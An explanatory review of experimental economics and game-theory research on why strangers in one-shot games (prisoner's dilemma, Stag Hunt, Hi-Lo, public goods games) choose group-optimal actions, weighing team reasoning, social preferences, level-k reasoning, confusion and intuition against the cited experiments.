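# Experimental evidence on group-optimal choice in one-shot games

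## What does it mean to choose for the group in a one-shot game?

Game theorists, experimental economists and social psychologists study group-optimal choice in one-shot games, in which people meet once, usually as strangers, and choose without talking to each other. Many choose the action that is best for the players as a group. Some do so when another action would have paid them more, and others when standard theory gives them no reason to prefer that action to any other. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about the cause. A player may want the other person to do well, dislike unequal results, have crudely assumed that the stranger would pick at random, or have misread the instructions. The player may also have asked "what should we do?" and then done one person's share of the answer.

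A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In an experiment, the payoffs are usually amounts of money. In formal game theory, they are numbers that represent everything a player cares about in an outcome, including kindness and fairness. The economist Ken Binmore bases an objection on this difference, which Gold (2014) discusses in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*. Binmore argues that if the numbers already include every motive, a rational player never takes an action that is sure to bring a lower number, and anyone who seems to do so was really playing a different game. This is true by definition, but experimenters cannot observe all-inclusive payoffs. They can set the amounts of money, and they want to know how people choose in response to them.

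### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gets a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a player at least as much as any other action whatever the other player does (here it always gives more). Yet two defectors get 2 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Mutual cooperation therefore Pareto-dominates mutual defection, meaning that it is better for at least one player and worse for none. But mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which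 is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player could gain by changing alone.

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) gives the general form of the prisoner's dilemma. Let *a* be the payoff to a lone defector, *b* the payoff to each player from mutual cooperation, *c* the payoff to each from mutual defection, and *d* the payoff to a lone cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* and *b* > (*a* + *d*)/2. The second condition means that each player would rather have mutual cooperation than an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator. In the matrix above, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while the even chance gives an average of 2.5.

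The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here the best outcome for the pair is an equilibrium, since a hunter whose partner goes for the stag does best to go too. But both going for hare is also an equilibrium, and hare is much safer. If *p* is the chance that the other goes for the stag, the expected payoff is 9*p* for stag and 7 + *p* for hare, so stag is better only when *p* exceeds seven eighths. A player who picks hare may care a good deal about the pair but not be that confident that the other will choose stag. A player who mainly wants to beat the other will also pick hare, as Colman and colleagues point out, because it is the only choice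 that can leave one hunter ahead.

Hi-Lo removes both complications.

| Hi-Lo | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players win a large prize if both choose Hi, a small one if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. A footballer who can pass left or right to a team-mate running into space is in this position if the chance of scoring is better on the left. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and either action can end in zero. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the one at Hi Pareto-dominates the other. Almost everybody finds the game trivial, and in experiments nearly everybody chooses Hi, but it is hard to explain why that choice is rational.

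### Why the game has to be played once

Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, describes a customer in a baker's shop who is holding a loaf but has not yet paid. Running off would save the price of the bread, but the customer would risk arrest, the baker would probably refuse to serve them again, and people whose trust they may someday want might be watching. Given these risks, paying is in the customer's own interest, so we cannot tell from it whether customers care about anyone else. Any game that the same people expect to repeat has the same defect as a test, because players may cooperate now to secure cooperation later.

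Repetition also confounds the test in the Stag Hunt and Hi-Lo, but in a different way. Players who have seen others choose stag ten times have good evidence about what they will choose next, and need only respond to it. Gold notes that in a single play between rational strangers, there is no prior reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

In most "one-shot" experiments, people play several different games in a row, each once with a given partner, and learn no results until the end. They therefore cannot reward or punish anyone for an earlier choice, or learn from it. Colman and colleagues paid each of the 81 participants in their first experiment between £4 and £13, based on one game drawn at random from those they had played. With this method, winnings do not accumulate across games, and any decision could determine the payment. The procedure cannot remove habits, however. People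 have spent their lives in repeated dealings, and some may follow a rule that serves them well there even when it costs them money in the laboratory.

### Best for the group by which standard?

A group-optimal choice is a player's part in the combination of choices that is best for the players taken together. In the three games above, it is fairly clear which combination that is. When payoffs are less symmetrical, different standards for what is "best for the players" can lead to different choices. Karpus and Gold (2016) show this in *Team Reasoning* with a small change to a prisoner's dilemma.

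| Lopsided dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The simplest standard is the sum of the payoffs (or their average, which ranks outcomes in the same way). Michael Bacharach, an economist who developed one of the two main theories in this field, used the average as an illustration in 1999. In this game, the total is 4 if both players cooperate, 2 if both defect, 3 if only the column player defects and 5 if only the row player defects. The best outcome by this standard is therefore the one in which the row player defects and the column player cooperates, which leaves the column player with nothing. Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit is worth as much to one person as to another. That may be a fair approximation for small amounts of money, but Karpus and Gold point out that the standard theory does not justify it for payoffs in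 the formal sense.

Pareto efficiency is a weaker criterion. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Bacharach took something like this as a minimum condition on what a group aims at. In this game it rules out only mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes are all Pareto efficient, including the two in which one player gets nothing.

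Sugden starts from each player's maximin payoff, the highest amount the player can guarantee whatever the others do. In the lopsided dilemma it is 1 for each player, since defecting always yields at least 1 and cooperating may yield 0. An outcome is mutually beneficial only if every player gets more than their maximin payoff, and here only mutual cooperation qualifies. This standard excludes the outcome in which the row player gets 5 and the column player gets 0, which a group maximizing its total payoff would accept.

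Sugden adds a second condition for larger groups, illustrating it with three drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Digging a way out costs 6 units, which those who dig share equally, and the open road is worth 4 to each driver. If all three dig, each ends up with 2. If two dig, they get 1 each and the third gets 4. All three then get more than the zero they could guarantee themselves, but Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual, because the two diggers would have had at least 1 each whatever the third did and so gain nothing from the third driver's part in the arrangement. The sum of payoffs does not capture this difference, since it is 6 whether one, two or three drivers dig.

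Mutual advantage does not by itself favour Hi in Hi-Lo, because the maximin payoff is zero and so matching on Lo is mutually beneficial too. Karpus and Radzvilas, in *Team reasoning and a measure of mutual advantage in games*, propose to measure how much mutual benefit an outcome brings. They first put each player's payoffs on a common scale, then count, roughly, only the gain over the threshold that every player receives. If one player gains 3 and the other gains 2, the mutual benefit is 2, because only one player receives the extra unit. Their measure selects Hi in Hi-Lo and mutual cooperation in the lopsided dilemma.

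An experimenter has to choose one of these standards before counting any choice as group-optimal. Karpus and Gold point out that a test of whether people choose for the group therefore also tests whether the game makes them think of a group, and whether the experimenter has guessed the group's goal correctly. If players don't choose as predicted, any of these three assumptions could be wrong. Symmetrical games make the guess about the group's goal fairly safe, which is a good reason to use them.

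### Self-interest and the puzzle of Hi-Lo

Many people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which contradicts the standard account of how they choose. On that account, each player makes the individually optimal choice, the one that pays them most given what they expect the others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to defect, whatever they expect.

Best-reply reasoning doesn't tell players what to choose in Hi-Lo. Choosing Hi is best if the chance that the other player chooses Hi exceeds one third, but the other player has reason to choose Hi only if they think the first player is likely enough to do the same. Both can see that the payoff of two from both choosing Hi is better than the payoff of one from both choosing Lo. This doesn't settle the choice, because each player controls only their own action, and its payoff depends on what the other does. If they expected each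 other to choose Lo, those expectations would support Lo just as well. According to Gold and Sugden, the formal theory doesn't count the players' shared preference for Hi as a reason to choose it.

Colman and colleagues show that assigning a probability to the other player's choice does not justify choosing Hi either. Suppose a player believes there is a 75 percent chance that the other will choose Hi. Hi is then worth 1.5 on average and Lo 0.25. But game theorists assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. If the argument for Hi were sound, the other player would foresee it and be certain to choose Hi. The chance would then be 100 percent, so the initial belief was unfounded. An assumption of 50 percent fails in the same way. This shows only that perfectly rational players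 cannot reach Hi by this reasoning. Real people may well hold such beliefs, and one of the rival explanations depends on it.

### Caring about the other player's payoff

Perhaps people are not selfish. A player with social preferences still maximises utility, but that utility gives weight to other people's payoffs, to equality or to the total. The simplest version is a weighted average of the two players' payoffs. Colman and colleagues take a player who puts a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff and 0.4 on the other's. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and cooperating with a defector is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. Outcomes that pay both players equally keep their original values.

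| Dilemma with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.0, 3.0 | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Defect | 2.8, 2.2 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Cooperating now yields more than defecting against both a cooperator (3.0 versus 2.8) and a defector (2.2 versus 2.0), so it is the dominant strategy and the dilemma is gone. Other weights can give the same result. Defecting always raises the defector's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so anyone who puts more than a third of the weight on the other's payoff will cooperate. Because this takes only moderate concern for the other player, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that anyone is thinking about a group.

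Other social preferences change the game less. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike being ahead of others and dislike being behind at least as much. A player who loses more than a third of a unit of satisfaction for each unit they are ahead will not exploit a cooperator in this game, because 4 minus the discomfort of being 3 ahead is less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. The same player will still defect against a defector, because cooperating would lower their payoff and put them behind. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. Gold observes that theories of this type usually turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, where the players still have to find out which equilibrium they are in.

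Applying the weights to Hi-Lo leaves the game unchanged. Matching on Hi is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, matching on Lo is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and a mismatch is worth 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same values, because the two players get the same amount in every cell and averaging their payoffs returns that amount. Maximising the sum only doubles every number in the matrix, and an aversion to inequality has no effect because the payoffs are always equal. However generous the two players are, each player's best choice still depends on what they expect the other to choose.

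Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, generalizes this result and also finds its limit. A change of payoffs rules out Lo only if a player prefers choosing Hi against a partner who chooses Lo, which gives both of them nothing, to matching on Lo, which gives each of them 1. Duijf proves that inequality aversion cannot produce this preference, and that no weighting of the two payoffs can produce it while leaving Hi a reasonable choice. The best-known theory of reciprocity, on which people repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, does not rule out Lo either. But if people have a more unusual preference, and value taking part in the best group action for its own sake, whatever the outcome, their transformed payoffs lead to the same choices as team reasoning in every game. So a change of payoffs can explain Hi, but caring about outcomes, one's own or other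 people's, is not enough. Players with Duijf's preference care about having done their part, which is very close to what the theorists of team reasoning originally meant.

### Guessing, and reasoning as a team

Level-k reasoning leads players to choose Hi without any concern for others. It starts with a naive level-0 player, who in the common version picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and makes the best response to that, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. Karpus and Gold note that researchers usually expect to find most people at level 1 or level 2. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close variant, players may allow for a mixture of lower levels. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player expects 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo, and so chooses Hi. A level-2 player foresees this and chooses Hi too. The guess about the other player is unjustified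 by the standards of perfect rationality, but in this game it still leads to Hi.

Level-k reasoning does less well in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 up defects, because defecting is best whatever they expect the other player to do. Only level-0 players cooperate, and they do so by accident. In the Stag Hunt above, a level-1 player expects an average of 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare, so they choose hare, and every higher level does the same. Level-k reasoning and a concern for the group therefore predict the same choice in Hi-Lo but different choices in the other two games, so we can't tell from the overwhelming preference for Hi alone which of them explains it.

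A player who uses team reasoning asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does their part in it. Gold and Sugden write this out as an inference to show that it is a form of reasoning with its own premises. The premises are that I belong to a group, and that it is common knowledge in the group that each of us identifies with it, that each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible, and that one particular combination of actions achieves this. The conclusion is that I should do my part in that combination. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose Hi, and they avoid circular reasoning about each other's expectations because they compare whole combinations rather than single actions. The same inference leads to stag in the Stag Hunt and, if mutual cooperation is best for the pair, to cooperation in the prisoner's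 dilemma. It doesn't determine a choice when two combinations tie for best.

The unselfish player of the previous section has different goals from a selfish player but still asks, "what should I do, given what the other will do?" A team reasoner asks a different question. Bacharach (1999) insists that choosing as a member of a team involves both the team's objective and "a distinctive pattern of reasoning".

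In Hi-Lo, the group-optimal choice is also an equilibrium choice, and nobody gives up any money by making it. Experiments with Hi-Lo and its more elaborate relatives can therefore test how people reason their way to a joint result, but not whether they would sacrifice anything for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group-optimal choice does cost a player money, but ordinary generosity is enough to explain cooperation, so the players' motives are in doubt as well as their reasoning.

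The idea came from moral philosophy. According to Sugden, David Hodgson first proposed it in 1967, while arguing that judging single acts by utilitarian standards and judging general rules by them require different modes of reasoning. Donald Regan developed it in 1980 into a theory he called cooperative utilitarianism. Both were concerned that each member of a group can do the best thing available, given what the rest are doing, while the group does badly. For example, two utilitarians who both choose Lo do badly, but neither can improve matters alone. Sugden brought the idea into game theory in the early 1990s, and Bacharach (2006), in *Beyond Individual Choice*, made it the core of a proposed revision of game theory, meant to cover both simple coordination and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

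Bacharach and Sugden meant slightly different things by choosing for the group. For Bacharach, identifying with a group is something that happens to a person, with a probability that depends on the situation, and anyone who identifies does what is best for the group even if others might not. Sugden's players act on team reasoning only if they have some assurance that the others will too. The two accounts differ in a prisoner's dilemma when a player expects the other to defect. In one version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and a lone defector gets 4. If the group's payoff is the sum, the group gets 5 when one player cooperates and 4 when neither does. A Bacharach-style team reasoner who is certain that the other will defect should therefore cooperate and take the 1. Sugden's team reasoner, with no assurance that the other will cooperate,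 is free to defect and take the 2.

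## How often do people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and is it more than confusion?

When strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once, usually between a quarter and two thirds of them cooperate, depending on the payoffs. In a one-shot public goods game, each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players. Each contribution returns less to the giver than it costs, yet people commonly put in 40 to 50 percent of their money.

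In 1995, David Sally reviewed 37 studies of social dilemmas and found a mean cooperation rate of 47.4 percent, with rates ranging from 5 to 96.9 percent. This often-quoted average is a poor guide to what strangers do when they can't talk and play only once, because the review includes games in which players could talk or met many times. Russell Cooper and co-authors came closer to that situation in *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996). They gave some players a new opponent in every game, so that nobody could benefit from building a reputation, and some of these players still cooperated.

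### How the payoffs change the rate

The cooperation rate depends on the payoffs, which is more useful to know than the average rate. In the general prisoner's dilemma, *a* is the lone defector's payoff, *b* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *c* is the payoff for mutual defection and *d* is the lone cooperator's payoff. The temptation to defect is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, the proportion of the lone defector's payoff gained by defecting. The risk of cooperating is (*c* − *d*)/*c*, the proportion of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. The gain from joint cooperation is (*b* − *c*)/*b*. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.33.

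*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies covering more than 3,500 participants. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained them in games that the same pair repeated a fixed number of times. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that people mostly fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy.

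That conclusion now looks doubtful. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners. Some weren't strict prisoner's dilemmas. In a few, a cooperator lost nothing by meeting a defector, and in two, cooperating with a defector paid better than defecting. In others, a pair earned at least as much in total when one player exploited the other as when both cooperated. Removing all of these left 36 games, in which the estimated effect of risk was more than four fifths smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original result therefore depended heavily on games in which mutual cooperation was not clearly best for the pair, though 36 games are too few to prove that risk is irrelevant.

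They then ran their own experiments with eight games that vary the three quantities separately. Mutual cooperation pays 500 in every game. The last three columns give the percentage of people who cooperated.

| Lone defector | Both defect | Lone cooperator | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
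| 600 | 200 | 20 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Risk had no significant effect on cooperation in any sample. Temptation reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but had no clear effect on the 1,609 who played only one. The one-game sample is the better test, because people who see the payoffs change from game to game may feel they are supposed to change their choice too. Only the gain from joint cooperation had a clear effect in that sample. The average cooperation rate was about 59 percent in the four games with a large gain and 52 percent in the four with a small one.

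The risk measure is relative to the payoff from mutual defection, so the games with a small joint gain also have twice the absolute loss from being exploited (220 instead of 110, for instance). Fear of being exploited could have produced some of the difference between these percentages. I doubt it produced much, since raising that loss by about 60 percent within each half of the table had almost no effect.

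In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), each of 348 people in California made a single choice in a single game. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator $1 and two defectors $2 each, while the payoff from mutual cooperation was $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session. As this payoff increased, the cooperation rate rose from 23 to 34 to 51 to 60 percent. A higher payoff both increases the joint gain from cooperating and reduces the temptation to defect, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also changes which outcome is best for the pair. At $3, two cooperators earn $6 between them, less than the $8 that a defector and a cooperator earn together. The totals are equal at $4, and mutual cooperation gives the highest total only at $5 and $6.

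In public goods games, a larger joint gain may not affect how much people give. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had people in groups of four make one decision each. Every unit in the pot paid each member 0.4 units in one condition and 0.8 in another. The higher return cuts the net cost of giving a unit from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles what the other three receive in total, from 1.2 to 2.4, so anyone who values other people's earnings has more reason to give. Yet average contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower with the higher return (95 percent confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.0 points higher). The players didn't expect others to give more either. The result held for British adults and for Austrian students, both online and in the laboratory.

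This is hard to explain if contributors are responding to the benefits they create. Contributions rise with the return when people play many rounds or compare several returns side by side, so perhaps people who see only one return can't tell whether it is high. A public goods game also lets people choose an amount in the middle, while a prisoner's dilemma makes them choose between two actions. Whatever the reason, an average contribution of nearly half is weaker evidence of a considered concern for the group than it seems.

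### Larger groups

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that adding players can raise or lower cooperation. In their public goods game, each online participant had 10 cents, and every group member received half of the total contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each member would end up with 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty. The average contribution was 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of forty. The share of people who gave nothing was 48 percent in the smaller groups and 21 percent in the larger ones.

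In their many-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 10 cents and creates 30 cents, which the other players share. If everyone cooperates, each player gains 20 cents, whatever the size of the group. In pairs, 41 percent cooperated, compared with 26 percent in groups of eleven. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence from the public goods game (*p* = 0.04 against 0.0002), but together the two results suggest that people cooperate less in larger groups unless the larger group also has more to gain.

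Neither of two simple social preferences predicts both results. A player who cares about their own payoff and the total should act the same way in a pair as in a group of eleven, because cooperating turns 10 cents into 30 in both. Aversion to inequality can explain the drop in the prisoner's dilemma but not the rise in the public goods game. A model that combines the two concerns fits both results, but it needs an extra adjustable parameter.

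Barcelo and Capraro prefer the cooperative equilibrium model, in which players forecast how the game would go if they acted as a coalition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model sets the chance that any other player abandons the coalition at the cost divided by the benefit, here one third. In a pair, a cooperator then has a two-thirds chance of gaining 20 cents and a one-third chance of losing 10 cents, for an expected gain of 10 cents. Because this is half of the 20 cents from full cooperation, the model predicts a cooperation rate of 50 percent. In a group of eleven, the chance that all ten others stay in is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or less than 2 percent, so a cooperator expects a loss and the model predicts no cooperation. The model predicts the right direction in both games, but a quarter of the people in the groups of eleven did cooperate.

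### Are cooperators confused?

A player in a public goods game earns the most by giving nothing. Since nobody can give less than that, a self-interested player who misunderstands the game can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity. Experimenters have tried to measure these mistakes by removing every other reason to contribute.

In 1995, James Andreoni tried to separate cooperation from confusion by removing the benefit to the group. Participants played ten rounds in groups of five that changed each round. Some earned money in the usual way. Others were paid according to how their earnings ranked against everyone else's. One player could move up the ranking only if another moved down, so contributing only helped rivals. Andreoni treated contributions under this scheme as confusion. A third condition showed players their rank but paid them as usual, to check whether thinking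 about rank itself changed behaviour. Andreoni concluded that on average about three quarters of players were cooperative, and that about half of these were confused while the other half understood that they could earn more by contributing nothing.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had each human play a repeated game with computers, knowing that nobody else in the group would receive any money. They compared contributions in this game with those in ordinary groups and also attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion. Confusion accounted for more of the cooperation in early rounds than in later ones, which matters for one-shot games because a player who decides only once has had no more practice than a player in the first round.

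In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West used a standard one-shot task in which people state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Many people give more when others give more, which is called conditional cooperation. Researchers usually explain it by fairness or reciprocity, but a computer has no interests to be fair to. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the people playing with computers were still conditional cooperators, much the same share as among people playing with humans, although they had answered control questions meant to ensure that they understood the game. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand it. Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* described people as just as generous towards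 computers as towards humans.

Players who contribute to a computer aren't necessarily confused. Houser and Kurzban point out that such a player might want to save the experimenter money. A player might also carry over a rule from ordinary life, such as matching what others give, without asking whether it makes sense here. That would be habit rather than a misunderstanding of the payoffs or concern for the group.

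Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the comparison with more training and a quiz that players had to answer correctly before continuing. Afterwards, only 2.5 percent of players in one experiment and 4 percent in the other failed a question about which contribution would earn them the most. People contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role in games with humans, and suggested that people who contributed to computers were mainly following social norms.

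Two published replies challenged this. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) noted that 74 percent of the players in the second experiment failed Burton-Chellew and co-authors' question, which asks whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute (it does not). The question that almost everyone passed asks for the best contribution when the others contribute 30 units in total. A player can answer it correctly without realising that zero is always the best contribution, or while believing that their own contribution can influence what others do in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about 40 percent of 2,042 people got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong after passing a quiz.

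In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training and so could not show that training had reduced confusion. They also noted that people still contributed substantial amounts to computers. In earlier work, Fosgaard and Wengström had found that many players also don't know which choice is best for the group. This is a serious problem for the study of group-optimal choice, since people can't deliberately do their part in the best combination without knowing what that combination is.

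Researchers also disagree about how much of the cooperation in repeated games is due to confusion. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) found that contributions fell fastest when players could see their own earnings, as one would expect if they were learning how to make money. More than half of the players said they had wanted to earn as much as possible. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard repeated game with one that gave players little information, and concluded that confusion and simple learning could not fully account for either cooperation or its decline.

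There is better evidence from one-shot games that confusion doesn't explain all cooperation. Before the game, Barcelo and Capraro asked participants which choice would maximise their own gain and which would maximise the other participants' gains, then asked the same about the others' choices. They excluded everyone who got any of the four answers wrong. Of the rest, 41 percent cooperated in the two-player dilemma, minutes after correctly identifying defection as the choice that would earn them more. The stakes were tiny, and passing a quiz doesn't guarantee full understanding, but it is unlikely that all of these cooperators were confused about the payoffs.

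Charness and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. If misunderstanding were the main cause of cooperation, one would expect them to cooperate less. Random mistakes also can't explain the highest cooperation rates. Defecting always pays more, so a selfish player who sometimes errs should still defect more often than not, and a player who chooses at random should cooperate half the time. In two of the games that Gächter and colleagues gave to people who played only once, 61 and 64 percent cooperated. Many of these people barely considered the payoffs, since they tended to expect the other player to choose whichever option was labeled A. But the labels were assigned at random, so a preference for A would not have raised the cooperation rate above one half.

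Confusion probably accounts for a good part of what people give in public goods games, especially in their first decision. It is a much less convincing explanation of cooperation in a two-by-two prisoner's dilemma, which has only four outcomes to understand.

### Is cooperation a first impulse?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in 2012 that people cooperate by intuition. On their account, habits from repeated dealings carry over into one-shot games unless people stop to think. To test this, they asked some players in a one-shot public goods game to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten. Among players who kept to the time limits, those told to decide quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more.

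In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated this experiment in a preregistered study. Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones again gave about 10 points more. But roughly two thirds of the people told to decide within ten seconds had taken longer, and when the researchers included everyone, the difference vanished (−0.4 points). Dropping the slow players removes most of one group and almost nobody from the other, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable. People who decide quickly may already be more generous, or may find the instructions easier.

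Time pressure may also make people misunderstand the game, which would raise contributions in a public goods game. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) used new instructions designed to improve understanding and still found support for intuitive cooperation. The researchers also worried about the opposite problem, that long, mathematical instructions would put everyone in a reflective frame of mind before the clock started.

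Meta-analyses don't clearly support the general claim that intuition favors cooperation. Rand pooled 67 studies in 2016 and found about 17 percent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition in games where cooperating could never increase a player's own payoff. A larger analysis in 2020, with 82 experiments and more than 29,000 participants, found a much smaller effect, which was undetectable without six experiments that had urged people to rely on emotion. Telling people to follow their feelings may suggest that they should be kind, so these experiments are weak evidence about what people do by instinct. Time pressure by itself probably has little effect on cooperation.

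### Four reasons for the same choice

Even when someone understands the game and cooperates, we can't tell why from the choice alone, and seeing how the cooperation rate changes with the payoffs often doesn't help. For example, Charness and colleagues raised the payoff from mutual cooperation, *x*, from $3 to $6 in their dollar games.

Let *x* be each player's payoff from mutual cooperation. An altruist who puts a weight of *w* on the other player's payoff and 1 − *w* on their own will cooperate with a cooperator if *w* exceeds (7 − *x*)/6. This threshold falls from two thirds when *x* is $3 to one sixth when it is $6, so more people should exceed it. A team reasoner who wants the highest total has no reason to aim for mutual cooperation when *x* is $3, but has a clear reason to when it is $5 or $6. For a selfish player prone to error, mistakenly cooperating with a cooperator costs $4 when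 *x* is $3 and only $1 when it is $6, so the mistake becomes easier to make.

A player may also treat the game as the start of a longer relationship, out of habit or in the hope of some return. If both players would stop cooperating for good after a single defection, cooperation is worthwhile when *x* is at least 7 − 5*δ*, where *δ* is the weight a player gives the next round relative to the present one. That weight must be at least 0.8 when *x* is $3, but only 0.2 when *x* is $6. All four kinds of player should therefore cooperate more as *x* rises, and the increase from 23 to 60 percent is consistent with all four.

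## What do people choose when the group's best outcome is not an equilibrium?

A prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, so people can make the same choice for very different reasons. Games with more actions can distinguish some of these reasons. Colman and colleagues (2008) used nine such games in their experiments, four presented as short stories and five as plain lists of payoffs. Each game has one Nash equilibrium and a different outcome that gives both players higher payoffs. A player who follows standard theory should choose the equilibrium action, while a player who wants what is best for the pair should choose the action that can lead to the better outcome.

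The same 81 people played all nine games, starting with the stories. Most were undergraduates, and each session had about 30 participants. The experimenters paired each person with someone else in the room but never revealed who. They paid everyone for one randomly drawn story (£9.48 on average) and one randomly drawn abstract game (£6.54).

### Four stories about money

In one story, the player and their best friend are collecting for charity, and the player picks one of five options.

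| Player gets | Friend gets | What the option maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £7 | The friend's payoff |
| £3 | £3 | Equality |
| £5 | £6 | The total |
| £6 | £4 | The player's own payoff |
| £4 | £1 | The player's lead over the friend |

The partner chooses from the same list, and each person receives the amount they give themselves plus the amount the other gives them. If both choose the option with the highest total, each gets £11. If both choose the self-regarding option, each gets £10. If they choose one of each, the person who took £6 for themselves gets £12 and the other gets £9.

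These four amounts form a prisoner's dilemma. The self-regarding option is dominant because it gives the player £6 whatever the partner does, and no other option gives more than £5. But if both players choose it, they earn less than if both choose the option with the highest total.

The other stories have the same structure. In one, two campaigners collect money to oppose a test site for genetically modified crops. In the remaining two, the money is a private gain, won in a prize draw with a neighbour or at online poker with a classmate.

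| Story | Highest-total option (self, other) | Self-regarding option (self, other) | Chose highest total | Chose self-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | £5, £6 | £6, £4 | 59% | 35% |
| GM crops | £4, £6 | £6, £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £5, £6 | £6, £2 | 23% | 54% |
| Poker | £4, £5 | £5, £2 | 22% | 59% |

When the money was for a public cause, people most often chose the option with the highest total, although its lead was statistically significant only in the charity story. In the two private-gain stories, they chose the self-regarding option most often, by a wide margin.

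The amounts of money can't explain the reversal. Choosing the highest total costs the player £1 in both cases, but it brings the friend in the charity story an extra £2 and the neighbour in the prize draw an extra £4. Someone with a fixed concern for the other person's earnings should be more willing to give up the £1 in the prize draw, but less than half as many people did so.

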